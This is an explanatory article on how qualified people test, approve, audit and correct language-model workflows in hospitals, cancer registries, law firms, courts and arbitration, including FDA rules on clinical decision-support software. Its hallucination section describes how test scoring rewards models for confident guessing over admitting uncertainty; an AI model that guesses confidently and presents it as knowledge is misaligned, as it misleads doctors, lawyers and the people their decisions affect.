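# Expert review and auditing of language-model workflows in medicine and law

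## What is being audited, and who is the human in the loop?

Hospitals, law firms and courts use language models, or are considering them, for parts of their paperwork. A language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to an instruction and an input. It can list the findings in a scan report, sort emails or draft a paragraph of a ruling. The work ends in a decision about a person, for which a doctor, lawyer or judge is responsible. None of them can re-read everything that goes through the model, and if they could, there would be little reason to use it. In expert review and auditing, qualified people check a share of the output, judge how far they can rely on the rest, and change the system when it goes wrong.

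Writers on the subject often ask for a "human in the loop", a person who can check, change or stop an output before it takes effect. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the medical literature, places that person at the critical decision points, where clinicians validate, refine or override the software's recommendations. This leaves open which outputs the person sees, what other information they have, and how long they have to review each output. The term would therefore cover both a clerk with a minute per report and a consultant with the whole patient file.

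### Prompts, subroutines and agents

Small changes to a prompt, the written instruction given to a model, can matter a lot (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025, *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*). Two hospitals that use the same model with different prompts are therefore running different systems, and an audit of one reveals little about the other.

A workflow is the ordered series of steps, some done by people and some by software, that leads to a decision about a case. Much of the software is ordinary code that does things like remove duplicates or check a date. A step that the code hands to a language model is a subroutine, which Raab and colleagues define as a named block of code whose input and output types are fixed in advance. A subroutine for pathology reports might take a report's text and return either "reportable" or "not reportable". The program can then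 reject an answer of the wrong form, but it can't check whether an answer of the right form is correct. The same report may also get a different answer on a second run, because the output can depend on chance.

*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a system in which the model chooses its own next steps and tools, and a workflow as one in which code written beforehand sets them. Agents suit open-ended tasks whose steps nobody can predict, but they cost more, and an early mistake can compound through the later steps.

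A fixed path is practical for reviewers because a check can sit between the same two steps in every case. An agent can also pause for a person, but it may take a different route each time, so an auditor has to reconstruct the route in each case before comparing them. Raab and colleagues prefer subroutines for work with real consequences. Their software records every prompt, input, output and piece of feedback, along with which output fed which later step. Developers can log an agent's steps too, so the two approaches probably differ more in how much effort an audit takes than in whether one is possible.

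### Two running examples

A cancer registry records every new cancer in a population. Laboratories send it pathology reports, the written findings of doctors who have examined tissue, and someone has to judge whether each one describes a tumour that the registry must record. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the registry in British Columbia does this. The registry must record a high-grade carcinoma in the pelvis, for example, but not a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, on the eyebrow. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), on a similar system in Kentucky, notes that definitions of a reportable tumour vary with state requirements and keep changing.

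The chain in British Columbia runs as follows, with the points where a person could step in set in italics.

1. Laboratories send about 855,000 reports a year.
2. Ordinary code drops about 285,000 of them, such as those on patients from outside the province.
3. eMaRC, a rule-based program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, searches the remaining 570,000 for cancer terms and marks about 127,000 as reportable. *A registrar could sample the reports that eMaRC passes over.*
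4. Two language models read those 127,000. A report stays in if either model returns "reportable" and drops out if both return "not reportable". *A registrar could sample the reports that drop out.*
5. The reports that stay in go on to the registry's further processing. *A registrar could check each one before it enters the record.*

Before the registry put the models into service in January 2024, registrars read all 127,000 reports by hand and threw out about 38,000. These models take no prompt. The registry fine-tuned them by training them further on 40,000 of its own labelled reports. To correct the models, staff have to change the training examples and train them again.

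The lawsuit example is invented. A customer sues a manufacturer over a failed pump and demands the company's documents about how it tested the pump, as the rules in the United States and some other countries allow. The company holds 200,000 emails and files.

1. A lawyer writes down what counts as relevant, and this text becomes the core of the prompt. *The lawyer can try the wording on a few dozen documents and revise it.*
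2. Ordinary code gathers the files and removes duplicates.
3. For each document, the model returns "relevant" or "not relevant" and a short reason. *A lawyer can read a sample from both piles.*
4. Lawyers read the relevant pile and hold back confidential exchanges between the company and its counsel. *A person sees every document here, but only from this pile.*
5. The company hands over what remains. *A lawyer can still stop a document just before this step, and hardly afterwards.*

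### Precision and recall

Suppose that the pump case had only ten documents, and that a lawyer who knows the case has read them all.

| Document | Lawyer's judgement | Model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | relevant | relevant |
| 4 | relevant | not relevant |
| 5, 6 | not relevant | relevant |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | not relevant | not relevant |

The lawyer found four relevant documents. The model selected five documents, including three of those four. Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant, here 3/5, or 60%. Recall is the share of relevant items that are selected, here 3/4, or 75%.

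A model can easily raise recall or precision at the other's expense. One that marked all ten documents relevant would have 100% recall but 40% precision, while one that selected only document 1 would have 100% precision but 25% recall. A single accuracy figure (seven right out of ten, in the table) can hide such failures. Gondara and colleagues tested one of their models on reports from 2021 before fine-tuning it, and it was right on 99% of the non-reportable tumours but only 2% of the reportable ones.

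The two errors also differ in who comes across them. The lawyer who reads the selected pile will meet documents 5 and 6 and remove them. Nobody reads document 4 unless someone goes looking in the discards. Raab's group found a pattern of this kind when they ran their own application, which pulls key quotations from public comments on energy and environmental projects, on 1,616 letters without any expert feedback. Of the sentences it quoted, 73.7% were ones that experts had also picked out, but it quoted only 23.1% of the sentences that the experts had picked. (The application looks for the most telling quotations while the experts mark whole passages, so some of that gap is by design.)

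The registry's rule that one "reportable" label is enough favours recall. In the tests, each model alone caught 95% to 97% of the reportable tumours. Together they caught 98%, but with more false alarms. The registry had set 98% as its target because its registrars were about that accurate. Subtracting 38,000 false alarms from 127,000 reports leaves 89,000 true ones, so missing 2% would mean roughly 1,800 missed reports a year. The number of missed tumours should be smaller, since one tumour can produce several reports.

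### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. The research paper of the same name (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

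Their explanation has two parts. In the main phase of training, a model learns what text is likely to look like. Spelling has patterns that it can learn, whereas a stranger's birthday has none. Imagine giving the model a half-and-half mix of true statements and random false ones, and counting how often it would misclassify them. Kalai's group prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − a calibration term

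where the calibration term measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text, and is usually small at this stage. For birthdays the middle term is tiny too, because each right date has 364 wrong ones. So a model that can do no better than a coin toss at telling true birthdays from false ones will mostly write false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect errors on at least a fifth of birthdays. The bound is no law of nature for finished products. A system that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would also be useless.

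Developers tune their models against tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning for these tests rewards confident guessing.

In medicine, a model's guesses are written in professional language. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, describes errors with the right vocabulary and coherent logic, whose subtle flaws readers often miss. It separates statements that are false, outdated or unverifiable from statements that depart from what the user supplied. A doctor can catch a summary that contradicts the patient's notes by checking the notes, but has to search elsewhere to catch an invented research paper. Omissions are harder to catch because no statement on the page looks wrong. *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative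 Processing* cites an evaluation in which nearly 40% of model-written discharge summaries had potential safety problems from missing content. Errors are also hard to spot when the output is only a label, such as "not reportable", because there is no other wording that could reveal the mistake.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations raised participants' confidence in an answer even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants had no expertise in the questions, and the models tested are now old, so this is weak evidence about how specialists would respond.

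### Testing, approving, auditing and correcting

"Human oversight" can refer to any of four activities. Each catches different errors, so an organisation that does one well may still miss errors that another would have caught.

Before a system is used, staff test it on past cases for which experts have already settled the answers, and compute its precision and recall. This exposes a generally weak system before it can hurt anyone, but it misses weaknesses that appear only in kinds of cases the test set lacks. Good test results also don't guarantee good results elsewhere. A model that excels at one clinical task may do poorly at another, and an earlier model at British Columbia's registry passed its tests but then failed an audit in live use.

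Approval means that a qualified person reads an output and accepts, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* says that a clinician should do this for all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility. Approval is the only one of the four activities that can stop an error before it harms a particular patient or client. But it depends on the reviewer's attention, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. Approving outputs one at a time also doesn't reveal patterns. If three doctors each fix the same wrong dose in one week, nobody knows that the error is common until somebody counts the corrections. Reviewers can also check only what reaches them, so in the registry they never see the reports that both models dropped. AMIA, the American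 Medical Informatics Association, warns that a human "check" is not enough and calls for continuous monitoring as well.

An audit is a planned examination of recorded outputs and how they were produced, usually using a sample. In *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024), experts classified randomly chosen reports without seeing the software's answers, so that those answers could not influence them. This gives an error rate, and comparing the errors may suggest a cause. It does little for cases outside the sample, some of which have already led to a decision. It can also miss rare errors. An error that affects one case in a thousand has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. The errors an audit can find also depend on which cases it samples from. In that study, the registry sampled from reports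 that eMaRC had marked as reportable, so the audit could not have found a tumour that eMaRC missed.

Correcting the system means rewriting the prompt, retraining the model or adding a rule. Editing one draft does not correct the system, because later drafts will come from the same prompt. Correcting the system does not find errors and can create new ones, so earlier test results no longer fully apply and someone has to test and audit again. The system can also change without anyone in the hospital requesting it. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, cites unexpected behaviour after software updates as a reason for continued human monitoring.

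Strictly speaking, only the person who approves outputs is in the loop. The auditor usually reviews outputs after they have taken effect, but is likely to know far more than the approver about how often the system is wrong. One person may do both jobs in a small practice, while in a hospital the doctor who signs may never see the audit.

### Why medicine and law are treated together

In both medicine and law, a licensed person is responsible for the decision, whatever software contributed to it. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, places ultimate responsibility on the physician, and a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. An error usually harms an identifiable patient or client. Both professions must keep records, which an auditor can review. Expert time is scarce, and auditing takes the registry's experts away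 from their other duties.

The registry example fits this description loosely. A missed report distorts cancer statistics, research and hospital planning, so it does a little harm to many people rather than harming a single patient.

These differences affect how people discover errors. A lawyer can check within minutes whether a cited case exists, and if the lawyer does not, an opponent has a strong reason to. Medicine has no opposing side to do this checking. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that models often give medical statements without an authoritative source, and a statement that is correct in general can still be wrong for a particular patient. A missed tumour can take months to become apparent, and the hospital may never learn of it if the patient moves away or dies of something else. Because the outcome is not yet known, medical auditors often have to compare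 a model's answers with the judgments of experts, who can also be wrong.

Law's advantage in the pump case is smaller than it looks. The customer's lawyers see only the documents the company hands over. If the model marks a damaging test report "not relevant", they have nothing to object to unless a copy turns up elsewhere.

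## Where are language models used in clinical and legal decisions?

The cancer registry and the pump lawsuit both use a model to sort documents. Elsewhere, models write up patient visits, suggest diagnoses or draft rulings. This section groups the uses by what happens to the output next, because that largely determines how much harm an error can do.

| What the output does | In medicine | In law |
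| --- | --- | --- |
| Records what happened | Note of a visit, summary of a patient's history | Transcript of a hearing, timeline of a case |
| Sorts cases or documents | Registry reporting, billing codes, triage | Document review, classifying court filings |
| Recommends an answer or an action | Diagnosis, treatment, draft reply to a patient | Legal research, draft ruling |
| Decides, because nobody approves it first | Chatbot's answer to a patient | Automatic ruling on bail |

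Some kinds of work belong in more than one row. Contract analysis counts as recording when the software lists each contract's renewal date, and as recommending when it proposes a change to a clause. An office that handles asylum or benefits claims could use a model to summarise interviews, pick out urgent cases or propose an outcome.

A step can also end up in the last row without anyone intending it. If a model sorts items and no one checks the ones it discards, the model has in effect decided what happens to them. This is the case for the reports that both of the registry's models reject and the emails that the model in the pump case marks "not relevant".

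### Hospitals and doctors

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate from survey answers from 2,203 hospitals that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Generative AI is software that produces new content, and for paperwork it is usually a language model. Use of generative AI built into hospitals' electronic patient records rose from 31.5% in 2024, according to Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, to 61% in 2025. The 2026 paper's claim that overall use more than doubled compares the 77% with the narrower 2024 figure, so use grew a little less than that comparison suggests.

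The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed doctors in January and February 2026. In a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, it said that 81% of them use AI in their practices. In the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% use it for at least one task. The 81% figure also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

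The table sets the two surveys side by side. A dash means that the survey gives no figure.

| Task | What the output does | US hospitals, 2025 | US doctors, early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit notes | Records | 73% | 28%, including billing codes and charts |
| Discharge summaries or instructions | Records | 34% | 30%, including care plans and progress notes |
| Summaries of a patient's record | Records | 33% for nursing handover, 26% for transfers | 28% |
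| Billing codes | Sorts | 45% | Counted with visit notes |
| Draft messages to patients | Recommends | 42% | 19% |
| Requests for an insurer's approval | Recommends | 30% | – |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | Recommends | – | 39% |
| Support for diagnosis or other clinical decisions | Recommends | 54% | 17% |
| Chatbots for patients | Can decide | 32% | – |

The surveys word the tasks differently, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes if only one ward was testing a tool. The 54% for decision support includes older software that predicts risks from structured data without a language model, so the share of hospitals using language models for this is unknown.

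**Visit notes.** An ambient scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. Most US hospitals now have one, which makes this the most clearly routine use of language models in medicine, but not all clinicians use it. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that its health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, 1,223 of them had used it, and 20.1% of visit notes included its work. Use may have grown since. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reports that adoption at Stanford Health Care had reached 48% when executives expected 30%.

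Access is also uneven. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) studied hospitals that use records software from Epic, the largest US supplier. In June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to an organisation that had installed an AI scribe or was installing one. After adjustment for size, finances and other differences, the rate was about 70% among non-profit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones.

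**Replies to patients.** Here too, staff may ignore most of what a hospital's software produces. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of language models in live patient care up to April 2025 and found only four. In one, a model drafted replies to 75% of patients' messages to a group of clinics, and clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. The clinicians reported feeling less burdened, although they spent about as long on their inboxes as before.

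**Coding and insurance.** Billing codes tell an insurer what a hospital did, so a wrong code can lead to a wrong payment. Before some treatments, the hospital must also ask the insurer to agree that the treatment is medically necessary. Models now write some of these requests, as the 30% in the table indicates. An insurer could also use a model to read them, in which case two models might process a patient's history before a person judged it. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven possible regulations by importance, clear liability for errors came first and rules on insurers' use of AI came fifth.

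Language models are already in routine use for registry reporting in British Columbia. The nearest evidence on triage in Artsi's review is a trial at the reception desks of two medical centres, where 2,164 outpatients dealt with either nurses alone or nurses helped by a model. Patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of cases with the model and 14.4% without it. Because the trial tested reception work, it doesn't establish that a model can safely judge who needs a doctor first.

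**Diagnosis and treatment.** Doctors seem more willing to look things up with a model than to ask it for a diagnosis. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers medical questions, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day (reported in O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). This looks high, since only 39% of the doctors in the AMA's survey used AI summaries of research at all.

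Several hospitals are trying out general-purpose assistants. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* describes a two-month pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise among hospital doctors, and in Kenya, Penda Health's clinics have tested a model that comments on a clinician's decisions during the visit. It is less clear whether such advice makes doctors much better. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* cites a 2026 meta-analysis in which working with a language model raised combined scores for diagnosis and management by about five percentage points. Some of these tools count as medical devices, and regulatory review can delay their use.

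Tools that advise patients directly are mostly at an earlier stage. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues describe software that would turn a diabetic's glucose readings and eating habits into a meal plan. They also mention an ongoing study of an asthma monitor that listens for changes in the patient's voice and alerts the patient.

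### One patient's record

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its patient-record software. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors from nine specialties held 482 conversations with it, mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. The patient described below is invented.

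A man arrives on a ward with pneumonia. Before choosing an antibiotic, his doctor asks the assistant to summarise his history. The software searches his data, the hospital's and region's clinical documents, and the medical literature for relevant passages. It then adds those passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The doctor reads the summary in the record software, where she can ask a follow-up question or open the record itself.

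The man is allergic to penicillin, but only a ten-year-old letter from another hospital mentions it. If the search misses that letter, the model never receives it. The doctor may then prescribe a penicillin even if every sentence in the summary is correct. Although she asked only for a summary and chooses the drug herself, the omission influences her choice as much as a bad recommendation would.

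Details in free text are a known weak point for language models. In another of the four studies in Artsi's review, a model extracted structured medication data with 98.7% accuracy, but its accuracy on free text was 77.1%.

Experts also find omissions when they compare summaries directly. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries of a patient's stay, one by a doctor and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5 against 5. Although the total scores were the same, both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in only 85.3%.

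The ratings alone don't show whether a difference of half a point in completeness means that the model left out trivia or that it occasionally left out an allergy. This may be one reason some hospitals are still testing a use that a third of US hospitals report. For instance, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes development and expert evaluation at a London hospital trust.

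Tracing such an error afterwards depends on what the hospital stores. The assistant in the pilot runs on the hospital's own computers, so the data need not leave the building. The researchers could count the conversations, so some record of them must exist. With the question, the answer and the patient's file, an auditor could discover that the allergy was missing from the answer. To find out why, the auditor would also need the passages that the search returned. If the old letter is not among them, the search needs fixing. If it is there, the model left the allergy out, and rewriting the prompt is a better place to start.

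### Law firms and courts

Lawyers used software to sort documents long before language models, so in a case like the pump lawsuit the model often replaces an older program as well as some human reading. Legal research has changed more visibly. Feiner's article in The Verge, *All rise for JudgeGPT*, reports that the two leading research services, LexisNexis and Westlaw, have both built generative AI into their tools.

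These tools also retrieve documents first and then write an answer from them. Feiner cites a 2025 paper that found the tools still made things up "at significant levels", though less than general chatbots. Both companies say their products have changed a great deal since those tests.

A search can also fail by omitting a relevant ruling. Suppose the pump manufacturer's contract caps the damages it must pay, and its lawyer asks a research tool whether courts enforce such caps. The tool returns five rulings that enforced them. All five exist and the quotations are accurate, so the lawyer finds nothing wrong when she checks them. But the search missed a recent appeal ruling that refused to enforce a similar cap. She advises the company to reject a settlement, then learns about the ruling from the other side's brief.

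Case law makes this kind of failure likely because the rule on a point often comes from a line of rulings, and a new ruling can change it. Even in a small, tidy collection, a search can miss the relevant rule. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that listens to a conversation and checks what people say about the law against a collection of official rules, made up mostly of 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes. The search found a correct rule for 105 (84%) of the 125 test claims that one of the rules could settle.

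The prototype is designed to reply "not covered" when it finds no suitable rule, which is safer than a confident wrong answer. A research tool that finds five good cases and misses the sixth has no such signal to give. (Nobody has put CLAIMGATE into service, and its authors wrote the test claims themselves. They tried it on statements about allergies too, with similar results.)

Courts have been slower than hospitals to adopt language models. The R Street Institute, a policy institute that favours light regulation, reports that 17% of US state courts use generative AI and that 70% prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business.

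Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge, keeps a language model open all day to search case records. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses one to summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings. Both refuse to use language models for decisions such as bail or custody. This matches guidance from the National Center for State Courts, which rules out automated decisions about imprisonment, family relations or health.

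An insurance dispute before a federal appeals court depended partly on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on the court, asked ChatGPT, which answered that it does. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom proposed that judges treat such answers as one source among several on the ordinary meaning of a word. Daniel Ho of Stanford objects that a chatbot is not a reference work on American English. Its answers also depend on how its developers tuned it, which judges cannot see.

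Ho and a colleague, Helena Lyng-Olsen, have reviewed how courts use AI. They count timelines of a case among the lower-risk uses. They put predicting the outcome of a case among the higher-risk uses, along with translation and transcription, even though these last two tasks look clerical. A mistake in a transcript becomes part of the evidence, and everyone who works from the transcript later will repeat it.

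A language model's error in summarizing evidence can affect a decision even when an official makes it. The risk is especially serious in asylum claims, where the applicant's own account may be most of the evidence. If a model's summary of the interview gives the wrong date for an arrest, the account may seem to contradict the applicant's written statement, and an official may conclude that the applicant is lying. A benefits office that used a model to condense doctors' letters would run a similar risk.

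### The AI arbitrator

Of the legal uses described here, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator comes closest to deciding a case. In arbitration, a private arbitrator takes the place of a judge, and this system, built on OpenAI's models, drafts the decision. So far it handles only construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it.

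In a hypothetical case, a roofer claims an unpaid bill of $30,000, and the building's owner refuses to pay because the roof leaks. Based on Feiner's description, the case would proceed as follows.

1. The roofer and the owner each submit their position and their documents, such as the contract, invoices and emails.
2. The software summarises these, lists the claims and counterclaims, builds a timeline and sets out the issues. One issue might be whether the roofer did the work that the contract required.
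3. Both sides read this and comment on anything that is wrong or missing.
4. A human arbitrator receives the summaries together with the comments, and goes through a series of screens to confirm or edit each issue.
5. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can add feedback.
6. The software drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's decision, with reasons. It draws on the association's handbooks, in which human arbitrators describe how they weigh different parts of a case.
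7. The arbitrator edits the draft and signs it.

The association projects that, with the new product, such cases will take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75, and cost at least 35% less. Much of the saving presumably comes from less reading, because the arbitrator starts from a summary instead of what may be hundreds of pages.

The third step is therefore important. Nobody told the doctor in the hospital example about the missing allergy, whereas the roofer and the owner know what happened, and each has a reason to complain if the summary leaves out something that helps them. This is a good safeguard against factual gaps, but it works less well for legal ones. Suppose the contract requires the owner to report defects in writing within 30 days, and he reported the leak after 50. A roofer without a lawyer may not realise that this clause could win him the case. If the summary also leaves it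 out, the arbitrator may never consider it.

The association says that its arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with one another as with the software. This is reassuring only if the arbitrators formed their own views before seeing the software's output, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to agree with it.

An auditor can't tell from the signed award alone how much of the draft the arbitrator changed, and would also need the first summary, the parties' comments and every version of the draft. If arbitrators sign nearly all drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent, or the arbitrators may have stopped reading them closely. To tell which, the association could give some of the cases to a second arbitrator who sees only the documents.

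## What must a clinician be able to check?

A doctor can accept, change or reject a model's advice, much as an arbitrator can with a draft award. How well she can check the advice depends on what the software shows her. In the United States, what the software shows also helps determine whether a regulator reviews it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software meant for diagnosing or treating disease. The maker of such software must then meet FDA's requirements, which for many devices include getting clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, which informs or recommends while a professional decides. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions.

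1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that measures the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
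4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of these conditions. The guidance is non-binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way.

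Software that advises patients or their carers can't qualify for the exemption, because the third condition requires that the advice go to a professional. The same model could therefore be exempt when it advises doctors but count as a device when it advises patients.

The conditions also concern what the software is for, rather than how clinicians use it. A product doesn't lose its exemption if a doctor accepts every suggestion, so a hospital can't treat the exemption as evidence that anyone is checking. FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their design makes independent review possible, which is a separate question from whether clinicians then catch the errors.

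### What the software should show

For independent review, FDA recommends that the clinician get the following.

- The purpose of the product, and the professionals and patients it is meant for.
- The patient information that it needs, how staff should obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be.
- A plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies.
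- With each recommendation, the relevant facts about this patient and a warning if any input is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The FDA asks for this however complex the software is, and even if the developer considers its workings a trade secret. It also wants the most useful information to come first, to avoid overloading the reader. Only the last item has to appear with the recommendation, and the rest can go in the labelling, which a busy doctor may never read.

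Two of FDA's invented examples show how a product can fail. In one, software reads a woman's record and her latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which facts mattered most to the result. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor can't get the full study reports and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match her patient.

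The FDA contrasts these with a tool for kidney failure that would pass. The tool shows which guideline it follows, how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and what expected information it did not find in the record.

### Urgent decisions

In the January guidance, FDA moved two other factors, the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation. The 2022 edition discussed both under the third condition, on recommendations. In the 2026 edition, FDA weighs them when it judges independent review, and it rules out software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. Some law firms' summaries say that FDA dropped the two factors, perhaps because it deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions in a small correction on 29 January.

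Urgency still affects the third condition in some of FDA's examples. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease for a doctor to consider, but it will treat the software like any other device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm for stroke or sepsis fails both the third and fourth conditions.

FDA's concern about time-critical decisions is automation bias, which it expects to increase when a user has no time to consider other information. FDA distinguishes two forms of this bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The guidance sets no time limit that defines a time-critical decision, so the developer of a tool that helps choose drugs on a ward round has to judge whether that choice is time-critical.

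### A model that suggests one drug

Suppose the hospital's assistant now reads the chart of the man with pneumonia and recommends an antibiotic as well as summarising his history. His penicillin allergy appears only in an old letter. The table applies the four conditions to different versions of this tool.

| Condition | Likely to meet it | Likely to fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of data | Reads the radiologist's written report and single laboratory results | Reads the chest X-ray itself, or hourly oxygen measurements |
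| Medical information | Uses current guidelines and approved drug labelling | Uses sources that nobody can verify |
| Recommendation to a professional | Gives the doctor a ranked list of suitable antibiotics | Orders the doctor to give one drug, or advises the patient |
| Independent review | Shows the guideline passage, the facts used and what is missing | Names a drug without support, or serves an emergency |

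Software that suggests a single drug can fail the third condition, because FDA says that a specific treatment output or directive doesn't count as supporting the professional. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is weaker than an exemption, because the product is still a device and FDA could change its approach. It also may not apply, since several antibiotics may suit the same patient. A cautious developer would have the model return a ranked list, which FDA clearly accepts, though a doctor in a hurry may read only the first option.

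The fourth condition is harder for a language model to meet. The model computes its answer from billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it chose one antibiotic over another. It can write an explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. If the "basis" of a recommendation means its cause inside the model, probably no language model could meet the condition today.

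FDA's wording supports a less demanding reading. FDA includes machine learning among the methods that a developer can summarise in plain language, and it asks for sources, inputs and test results but not for a trace of the calculation. On this reading, the basis for a recommendation is the evidence that supports it. The doctor opens the guideline passage, compares its criteria with her patient and looks for reasons against the drug, such as an allergy or failing kidneys. If the drug still seems appropriate, she has grounds for prescribing it that do not depend on the model.

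This is probably the workable interpretation, but FDA doesn't name a language model in any of its examples, so developers can't be sure of it. FDA also says that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient helps the clinician, and the mammogram tool failed partly because it didn't reveal the most influential facts. A language model could easily write a plausible but wrong list of these facts. FDA wants a description of the data that lets the doctor judge whether they represent her patients, but a developer who builds on another company's model may know little about its training text. A tool that answers from the model's training alone, without retrieving any documents, would have almost no basis to show for its answers.

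Even good evidence on the screen would not show the doctor that the allergy letter is missing. Software can report an empty field, as the FDA asks. It could also list the documents its search returned and state that none of them mentions allergies, so the doctor would know to ask the patient.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy, and FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches in the paper. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, new legislation is almost certainly necessary.

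Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Covington expects this could take months or years. Its *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the process with FDA's earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019. Until new guidance is issued, the January guidance remains FDA's account of which decision support is exempt.

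The paper places each function of a product on a grid. One axis is what the function does, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the first axis: a function may inform, direct an action, act under a professional's supervision or act on its own. A heart disease risk score informs, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action.

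Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the most detailed account of the paper in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although it is also only information. FDA considers a firm instruction just as directive when "talk to your doctor" is added. Advice to patients may count as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients can't check it.

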